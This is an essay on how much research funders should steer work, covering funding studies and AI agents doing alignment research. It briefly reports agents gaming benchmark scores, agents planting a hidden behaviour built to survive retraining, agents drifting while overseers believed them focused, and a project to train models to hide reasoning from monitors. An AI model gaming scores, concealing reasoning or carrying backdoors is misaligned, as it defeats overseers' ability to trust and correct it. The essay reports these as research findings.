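Avin compared several ways for a single central funder to choose among these candidates. To imitate peer review, the funder picked the most significant projects it could see, but it could see only those similar to present or past work. In a lottery, projects were chosen regardless of significance. A mixed system, which Avin calls "triage", gave half the money to the best visible projects and distributed the rest by lottery among projects the funder couldn't see. Completing a project used up its significance. In some versions of the model, a major discovery also made similar projects less novel and opened up a new area elsewhere.

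After 50 simulated years, the lottery had produced more significant results than peer review on landscapes with 10,000 or more possible projects. Peer review kept funding projects in familiar areas. The results depended heavily on how far the funder could see. The lottery beat peer review when the range was two or three steps, and the mixed system kept an advantage even at four or five. Avin thinks a short range is realistic, because an earlier study found that real reviewers gave much lower scores to proposals in which more than 70% of the key terms were new.

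The simulation compares ways of selecting proposals, and Avin's funder never dictates a project, so it isn't a direct test of steering against delegation. Its peer reviewers are a bit like a funder in the θ and φ model who is sure about part of the field and knows nothing about the rest. A lottery uses no knowledge of θ or φ, and it outperforms peer review because it sends some people to places where nobody has looked.

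This advantage depends heavily on where the newcomers appear. Avin places them at random, but admits that this is probably unrealistic because training and social networks affect which projects people consider. If most new alignment researchers propose work on interpretability, a lottery will mostly fund interpretability. The simulated scientists also have equal skill and share their findings only when a grant ends. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model. Still, an alignment funder that doubts its own judgement of unfamiliar work could spend part of its money as the mixed system does, by drawing lots among competent proposals unlike anything it has funded.

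## Degrees of steering and the knowledge each requires

A funder who chooses by lottery among competent proposals still steers research a little by deciding which proposals are competent. Other forms of steering go much further and require different knowledge.

| Form of steering | What the funder has to know |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful work | What could happen if the work succeeded |
| Choosing people | Who has chosen problems well before |
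| Naming broad topics | Which subjects matter and get too little work |
| Choosing projects | Which approaches look likely to work, and in whose hands |
| Founding organisations to fill gaps | What is missing, what would fill the gap, and who could run it |
| Directing daily work | What each group found out this week |

The knowledge needed near the top changes fairly slowly, and a funder can get much of it by reading and asking around. Further down, the knowledge is more local and goes out of date faster, so the case against steering gets stronger. The order is rough, since judging people takes tacit knowledge too. It is also based on how much the funder needs to know, which differs from how much freedom researchers keep. For example, founding a good organisation takes a great deal of knowledge, but the funder can then leave its staff alone for years.

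### Refusing harmful work

Suppose a group wants to train models to hide their reasoning from monitors, so that others can study the problem. To decide whether this is too dangerous, a funder mainly needs to know what people could do with the finished technique. The group's local knowledge of whether the project will succeed matters much less.

But one funder's refusal achieves little if another will pay. When many funders decide separately, the most optimistic of them determines whether a harmful project goes ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project would do harm of 1 on some scale, and each funder's estimate of its value is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder will mistake it for a beneficial project 16% of the time. If ten funders judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

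1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Giving every funder a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic funder then decides. A project with a benefit of 1 would win approval from all ten funders only 18% of the time.

The funders can largely solve this without a central authority. If each rejects any project it values below 1.1, the harmful project's chance of being funded falls to about 17%, while the beneficial one is still almost always funded. Each funder only needs to know roughly how many others there are. These figures hold only if the funders' errors are independent. If all ten make the same mistakes, they are no more likely than a single funder to fund the harmful project.

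A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* suggested that a central team screen out clearly bad projects and let funders choose freely among the rest. This would centralise almost nothing except the judgment of harm. Another doubted that funders could stop many risky projects, since someone with a risky idea in a fashionable area like AI can probably find a rich individual to fund it. That commenter wanted funders to explain the danger plainly to such applicants and offer them a call with a specialist.

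A central screen can also be wrong. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post about grantmakers thought that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. And the screeners have to define harm narrowly. If "harmful" includes anything that might speed up AI progress, it covers much of alignment research, and the screeners end up choosing the projects.

### Choosing people and leaving them alone

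In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the money and put nearly all his effort into the third. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

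*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) begins with this story and then tests whether scientists in general do better with such freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, funds "people, not projects". It usually appoints scientists for five years and renews them at least once. Its first review is lenient, and scientists it drops get two more years of funding. NIH project grants typically last three to five years and pay for work the applicant has specified in advance.

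Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and, for comparison, 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. Because the funding wasn't assigned at random, they gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in measures such as earlier highly cited papers and NIH funding. They dropped 49 people who had no good match and compared how each group's output changed over time.

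By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and of papers in the top 1% by 97%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops (papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment). One would expect people who take bigger risks to produce more flops, and the increase is harder to explain if HHMI had merely picked rising stars. The HHMI scientists' research topics also changed more than the prize winners' did.

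Azoulay and colleagues can't rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. The comparison also can't separate the effect of freedom from that of the program's other features, which included generous budgets and detailed criticism from eminent scientists. The HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar of funding than those on NIH grants. The HHMI scientists were also an elite group, so the result may not hold for ordinary applicants.

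A funder who chooses people needs to know far less about tractability than one who chooses projects, but needs evidence about the people. HHMI's typical appointee was close to a tenure decision and had run a laboratory for several years, and highly cited papers from that period strongly predicted who was appointed. Many alignment researchers have no such record. The benefit was also slow to appear, as the output of HHMI appointees and the comparison group stayed about level for three years and began to diverge only after four or five. Alignment projects are often quicker than biology experiments, but a funder who expects superintelligence in three years can't count on seeing the benefit in time.

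### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A funder can also set money aside for a subject and invite researchers to propose the work. NIH staff do this partly to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants, so they are using field-level knowledge. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls for proposals to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on.

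Each call offered roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers looked at who applied and found that the topic's closeness to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a call had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

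Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that a 30% change of direction costs about $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. An online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives an example of how even a small change can be expensive. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, while working on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average step away. Myers estimates that the virologist would want about four times as much expected grant money to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue one.

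A call for research on a topic mostly attracts people who already work near it, but it still has an effect. Myers compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances were worse because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. The published paper adds that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

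Scientists may be reluctant to change subject because equipment is expensive (a single piece of biomedical equipment can cost over $100,000), because they would give up local and tacit knowledge of the old subject, or because they like the old subject better. If the reluctance is mostly a matter of taste, a funder can overcome it with money alone. But if it mostly reflects knowledge that would go to waste, the funder is paying people to become worse at their work, at least for a while.

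Switching subjects is probably easier in alignment, where much of the equipment is rented computing time. It should be easiest for students, who have little to abandon, although Myers studied scientists who had already published. Myers was surprised that hardly any major funder pays scientists just to change subject, without expecting new results at the same time. An alignment funder could offer six months' pay for this. A group that had lost faith in its method could then use its own judgment to choose its next subject, so the funder wouldn't have to choose one.

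### Programme directors who have done the research

The US defence research agency DARPA hires scientists and engineers for a few years and lets each of them decide which projects to fund. ARPA-E, which made its first grants in 2009, does the same for energy research. Each of its programme directors sets a technical target and invites proposals. In 2010, for example, one programme sought battery systems for electric cars at $250 per kilowatt-hour, when they typically cost $800 to $1,200. Outside experts score the proposals, but the director can ignore the scores, and the head of the agency nearly always accepts the director's choices.

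This is the best counterexample to the idea that the centre lacks tacit knowledge. Someone who has spent years building batteries can judge a battery proposal much as its author can. Unlike the go-betweens in Collins's study of lasers, who couldn't help because they had never built one, these directors have hands-on experience in their field. They also see every proposal in their programme, whereas the median outside reviewer saw six. In interviews, directors said they picked a range of approaches so that at least one might reach the target, which a reviewer with six proposals can't do.

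Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 to see how directors used this freedom. For each programme, they identified which proposals would have been funded if directors had chosen the same number by average review score alone. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished, 55% were not among them. Proposals with better scores were still more likely to be funded, but among those with the same average, directors favoured the ones that divided the reviewers. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal more than one hostile reviewer hurt it.

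The projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. The main exception was projects with an especially low score from one reviewer, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't observe how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out, and the real test, better energy technology, will take decades. Kearney also invests with a firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded. The study therefore shows that directors choose quite differently from panels, with little visible loss, but it gives no reason to think they choose better.

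Permission to use their own judgment isn't enough to make funders use it. The US National Science Foundation once let its staff commit up to 5% of its budget to grants without the usual peer review, and according to the Good Science Project they used about 0.6%. ARPA-E's directors serve three-year terms and can't make a career at the agency, so they have less reason to avoid risk.

The short terms also limit how outdated a director's knowledge can get, but three years is a long time in alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that half of what a director knows about current methods goes out of date each year. On average, 42% of it would still be current over a three-year term, against 72% over a one-year term. A director who left Google DeepMind's interpretability team early in 2024 would have had to learn from former colleagues about the doubts that led the team to change course. Research taste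 presumably lasts longer than knowledge of particular methods, and a director who talks to researchers every week can replace some of the outdated knowledge. One-year terms would keep directors more current but leave them little time to design and complete a programme. Directors could also keep doing research part-time, though they would then be judging their rivals.

Even expert directors can't list every promising approach. ARPA-E therefore also holds an open call every three years. An official quoted by ExecutiveGov said these calls had turned up "areas that we had no idea existed".

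### Coefficient Giving's shift to active grantmaking

In active grantmaking, the funder has to supply the idea that an applicant would otherwise bring. Muehlhauser says this usually takes far more time and context than responding to applications. One commenter on his post, who had some experience helping to start organisations, thought it was usually more effective to found one yourself than to get other people to found a couple. The commenter wrote that it is hard to convey a vision to someone else, and hard to find a talented person who isn't already doing something as good. The first difficulty sounds like a problem of tacit knowledge. The second depends on local knowledge, since the candidate knows best what they would be giving up.

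Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, much of it with founders from outside Coefficient Giving's immediate networks, but doesn't say how many attempts failed. To free staff for this work, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals, although Muehlhauser would have preferred to do both. The open call was one way to hear about problems its staff hadn't thought of, and ARPA-E uses its own open call for the same purpose. Researchers can still send unsolicited ideas, but those who don't know anyone at Coefficient Giving are probably less likely to.

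Other changes went the opposite way, or seemed to.

| Move | What it centralises | What it delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an open call | Which ideas get a hearing | Nothing |
| Founding organisations | Which gaps to fill, and who fills them | Most decisions after the start |
| Requiring fewer approvals | Nothing | The verdict on a grant, to the grantmaker who investigated it |
| Larger renewals for existing groups | Which groups grow | Which problems those groups work on |
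| Granting $160 million to Resolution | The leader and the general style of research | The choice of research areas, staff and experiments |

Moving approvals closer to the staff with the most context shifts decisions from senior staff to grantmakers, but researchers get no more choice. The larger renewals do give researchers more choice, because a group with two years of money can change direction without looking for a new funder. Coefficient Giving, for instance, recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, after encouraging grantees to bring it bigger plans.

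### Resolution's research directors

Resolution's leaders will make many of the decisions that a foundation would otherwise make about separate grants. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several approaches, any of which could fail. Possible areas include methods for overseeing more capable AI, theories of how networks learn, and game theory. A handful of research directors will report to Geoffrey Irving and have "substantial autonomy" over the direction, hiring and culture of their own areas. The final list of areas depends on which directors join, so Irving will mostly be choosing people.

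That is near the top of the order, and Irving is better placed to do it than most foundation staff, having worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind. Resolution calls the skill "meta-research taste", the ability to recognise and promote people with good research taste. ARPA-E looks for the same tacit knowledge in its directors, and Irving can keep his more current by working alongside the researchers.

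The risk is that the approaches will fail together. Separate organisations with separate leaders make different mistakes, but Irving chooses all of Resolution's directors, who share a commitment to theory and to automating research. Somebody who thinks automation is a distraction would be unlikely to be chosen to lead a division. Resolution's founders also worry about uniformity, and they plan to resist it by making the portfolio part of the organisation's culture and by supporting other groups. The grant includes a small budget for funding researchers elsewhere. How well the federation works will depend on what Irving does when a director wants to pursue something Irving thinks is hopeless, and the published plan doesn't cover that case.

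The funder needs to know rather little to apply the terms of the grant. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving can check both without judging whether a theorem is promising. However, the hiring condition rewards growth, which may tempt Resolution to hire faster than it should. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, enough time to assess Irving and the plan but not to form a view on each line of research.

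Neither organisation's published plans call for the funder to direct daily work. But a colleague of Muehlhauser's writes that grantmakers sometimes help new initiatives by "advising on object-level decisions", meaning decisions about the work itself. Such advice can be useful, and a grantee with several funders can ignore it when it is wrong. Coefficient Giving will be Resolution's only funder at first, so Resolution's staff may find such advice harder to ignore.

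## AI agents as researchers and the knowledge problem

A funder who directs daily work has to know what each group learned that week, which is hard when the groups are scattered and busy. It may be much easier when the researchers are AI agents, programs that propose ideas, write code and run experiments on their own. An agent can record every experiment as it runs, and a funder or company can read the record the same day. Whoever pays for the computing also decides how many agents there are.

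The first two premises of the case against steering look weaker when the researchers are AI agents. Copies of one AI model start out knowing the same things and differ only through what each one tries. What they learn can also reach a funder quickly, because an agent can automatically log the failed training runs that a person would need weeks to write up. Even the knowledge a model can't put into words is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and its owner can copy those, while nobody can copy a senior researcher.

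### When headquarters can own what the manager knows

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can shift control towards the centre by turning tacit knowledge into records that others can use, and by letting the centre process far more of these records. They write about firms and economies, so applying their argument to research takes some care.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Everyone can put effort into things that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the proceeds afterwards, and a manager's share depends partly on what the manager could have earned alone. A manager who owns the café could earn more alone, and so has a stronger reason to make the effort.

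Suppose first that the manager's knowledge can't be passed on. The ovens are then useless to headquarters without the manager, so owning them gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, while losing them weakens the manager's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that the manager should own them, which is their version of Hayek's argument. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own the ovens and the knowledge together, and the gains from coordination start to count. Let λ be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together, and let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if

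λ > 1 + 3α

so with α at 0.2, coordination has to make the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. (Central ownership can still be better below that threshold, but the model doesn't guarantee it.)

With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can follow only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés and the same α, the threshold is about 6.2 if headquarters can follow two of them and 1.24 if it can follow all ten. A grantmaker with perhaps five days a year for each researcher is closer to the first case, though software that reads every log could move the grantmaker toward the second.

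Mrs. Fields Cookies did something like this in the 1980s. Headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the co-founder, Debbi Fields, as saying that the manager's job was to carry out the plan.

The model also supports independence less strongly for an AI agent than for a café manager. Its case for local ownership depends on the manager's incentive to learn, and an agent has no outside income to protect. That leaves Hayek's simpler point that whoever decides should have the relevant knowledge.

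Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions under which the shift fails. AI may handle common cases well but lack data on rare ones. Messages may travel too slowly, or unplanned events may arise, so that even machines need authority to act locally. The law may require human decisions, or people may prefer them. Local decisions may also work better, they write, in periods of "turbulence, innovation or uncertainty". They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. That may be right, but research on unsolved problems deals largely with rare cases and uncertainty.

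Once recorded, knowledge can also move from the center outward. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A café owner with good enough AI could do the forecasting and stock planning that once required a large company, and might leave the chain. In alignment, a small group could use AI to track what everyone else is working on, which would give it some of the overview that funders now claim as their advantage.

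### Knowledge that appears only when somebody acts

Several critics think that no amount of processing would be enough. Cosmos Institute, replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's market research consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people turned out to want it. Better analysis of the surveys wouldn't have helped, because the product itself partly created the demand.

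The same essay retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner that illustrates a different gap. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have made in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't noticed what she could do with them. A foundation could likewise have every log in the field and miss an opportunity.

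Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, takes a similar view, drawing on Lynne Kiesling's idea that some knowledge exists only during purposeful action. Davidson expects AI to bring more planning but not necessarily better planning. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, likewise argue that advances in computation can't replace discovery through market competition, which Hayek described in his 1968 lecture.

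This objection is a good one against a planner who only reads records, but it is weaker against one who runs agents, because in much of machine learning, trying an idea means running a computation. A company that starts a thousand training runs is producing facts that nobody had before. The critics are still right that the company can't work out beforehand which runs will be worth having. So whoever owns the agents must decide, much like any other funder, how much to tell them about where to look.

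### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In spring 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment that bears directly on this choice. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

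The teacher was a small language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A student no better than its teacher gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels gets 1.

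Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own workspace and could post findings to a shared forum, share code, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The researchers had far fewer hours and were tuning existing methods, so the comparison is better evidence of what cheap, plentiful effort can do than of whether people or agents have better ideas.

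Trying many different things may be enough for a problem of this kind. AI models did poorly at choosing between research proposals in the TASTE study, but Wen and colleagues doubt whether agents need research taste if they can try enough different things.

### Vague directions and detailed instructions

In the run that reached 0.97, each agent began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine got no suggestions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, these agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline, which puts them a little below 0.69.

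This result favours light steering. The agents without directions could read one another's findings, as Polanyi's scientists do, but still converged on similar work. Researchers outside the team got better results by assigning the agents different directions, which took very little knowledge. The agents succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers would have lost those results if they had assigned only the directions they believed in.

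Agents did worse with more detailed instructions, which favours giving them local freedom. Wen and colleagues had some agents follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a small test, training in full, analysing the results and starting again. Agents without a workflow did better. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, they first tested it with a low-compute experiment, whereas agents following the workflow tended to go on to full training.

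Ready-made ideas also did much worse than vague directions. Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas beforehand, but too many were of the same type, and many that sounded well founded didn't work. An agent committed to one of these kept using computing time on it after the first bad results, when it would otherwise have moved that time elsewhere.

Another failed approach was a search program that kept the ideas that scored well, varied them, and gave extra chances to neglected directions. It could maintain variety, but like a funder who looks only at outcomes, it ignored what happened during each experiment. If a badly chosen setting made a run fail, the program might drop the whole direction, while an agent could read the training log, fix the setting and try again. The log contains local knowledge in Hayek's sense, which is useful to whoever can act on it.

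Agents also did best when they had a full copy of everyone's findings in their own workspace, rather than a central database to search. Having the copy let them come across findings they wouldn't have known to look for. The equivalent for human researchers is a map of the field that they can browse.

These lessons about instructions and sharing all come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues didn't test the lessons at full scale. The comparison of directions is better documented but involves only one team of each kind. Nine copies of a single model are an extreme case, since they share all their tendencies. People with different training might spread out more without help, although alignment researchers do cluster.

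Designers of other research agents haven't settled how much to centralise. *MELD* (2026) argues mathematically for assigning directions jointly while each agent learns privately from its own results. Joint assignment does at least as well as independent choice if sending one agent in a direction makes the others less likely to go there. In *AutoScientists* (2026), by contrast, agents settle their directions through discussion and shared forums, and *Agora* (2026) cites Polanyi's 1962 essay as a model of local choice with a shared public record. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that central coordination of agents brought large gains, up to 80%, only on tasks that split easily into parallel parts.

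Even agents that choose their own directions have less independence than the citizens of Polanyi's republic. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* asks whether AI systems are participants in science or tools, and if they are tools, whose. Anthropic chose the model, the problem and the score in its experiment, so the agents made their own choices only after the decisions that a foundation usually cares about most.

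### Human ideas against the agents' own

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents do better when an experienced person chooses where they start. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed, combined over three to five public benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

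Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the human proposals. The difference between the best of each was smaller, with the agents' best method only 20% better than the best human proposal.

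The human researchers couldn't iterate, because they only wrote down a method and somebody else ran it. This did more harm because the scoring used a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. An agent that got such a result could repair the method by the next morning, but a human researcher never saw it. The comparison therefore kept the human researchers from seeing results and changing course, which is the advantage that matters most in the argument for delegation.

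The agents also had many more attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, while people supplied about four ideas per failure. If all the ideas had come from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only 1.0. Chen and colleagues treat the result mainly as a reason to divide the labour, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

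The test of steering itself was fairer. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from one human idea, and these performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The steering was mild, since agents had to try the human idea faithfully but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both sets of agents had also read the published literature, which is full of human ideas. The result therefore shows that one more idea from an experienced person added little, but it doesn't show that agents don't need human ideas.

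A further test on jailbreaks does not fit well with the April result. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one that all their agents shared, and seven got a different one for each of their five agents. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. Different starting ideas produced more variety at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, about ten in eleven methods belonged to the same family in all three kinds of team.

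Assigned variety seemed to help a lot in April and not at all in August, and the August test had more repetitions. A plausible explanation is that the problems differed. Researchers had already published good methods against jailbreaks, so agents lost little by converging on them. On weak-to-strong supervision, earlier methods had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so agents potentially gave up much more by staying close to familiar ideas. If so, light steering towards variety is most useful where nobody yet has a method that works well.

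In the August study, agents also did worse on sycophancy when their methods were restricted. Agents free to use any training method closed 26.4% of the gap. When Chen and colleagues allowed only the simplest method, training on example answers, agents closed 4.5%, even though they could build any examples they liked. Allowing one more technique raised this to 18.7%. A manager who had insisted on the simplest method would have lost most of the benefit and might never have found out.

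Removing the forum where agents saw one another's results cut the score on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%. Polanyi would predict this drop, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than 6.2 percentage points.

### Who chooses the score

Both studies used problems with a measurable score, and the agents in both sometimes gamed the score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to supervise, and that automating them could produce convincing but badly mistaken assessments of safety. Running a thousand agents on a problem helps a centre only if it can tell which of them succeeded.

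High scores may not carry over to other tasks or models. The best method from April recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it brought no significant gain. They suspect this was partly because they applied it in a simple way. The August study had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the same auditing tool guided the search and measured the result, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive further training.

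Choosing the score is a form of steering, and it takes knowledge that the centre may not have. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so on one of them it made the model worse. The researchers found it hard to predict which benchmarks would produce methods that generalise. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing such tests. People may still have an advantage in designing them, since *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied how people direct agents in creating benchmarks, found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas.

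The centre also has to understand what the agents write. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs groups of four to six agents, describes three cases in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred reports, which drift into private jargon. In one case the researcher in charge thought that every agent had stayed focused, but questioning the agents partway through showed that several hadn't. In another the researcher dismissed a run entirely, although it contained stretches of real work. The second premise still holds in a modified version, because the knowledge reaches the centre in time but not in a form that a busy person can use.

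In the team's most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training wouldn't remove it. They reached the top score almost at once, so the score was no longer useful, and they devised harder tests of their own, which they used to find a method that worked. A repeat run went much the same way. But on a more open-ended task, gathering evidence for a blog post, about 150 submissions left the post almost unchanged. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give such agents would want to know beforehand which kind of task they had, and three cases are too few to work that out from.
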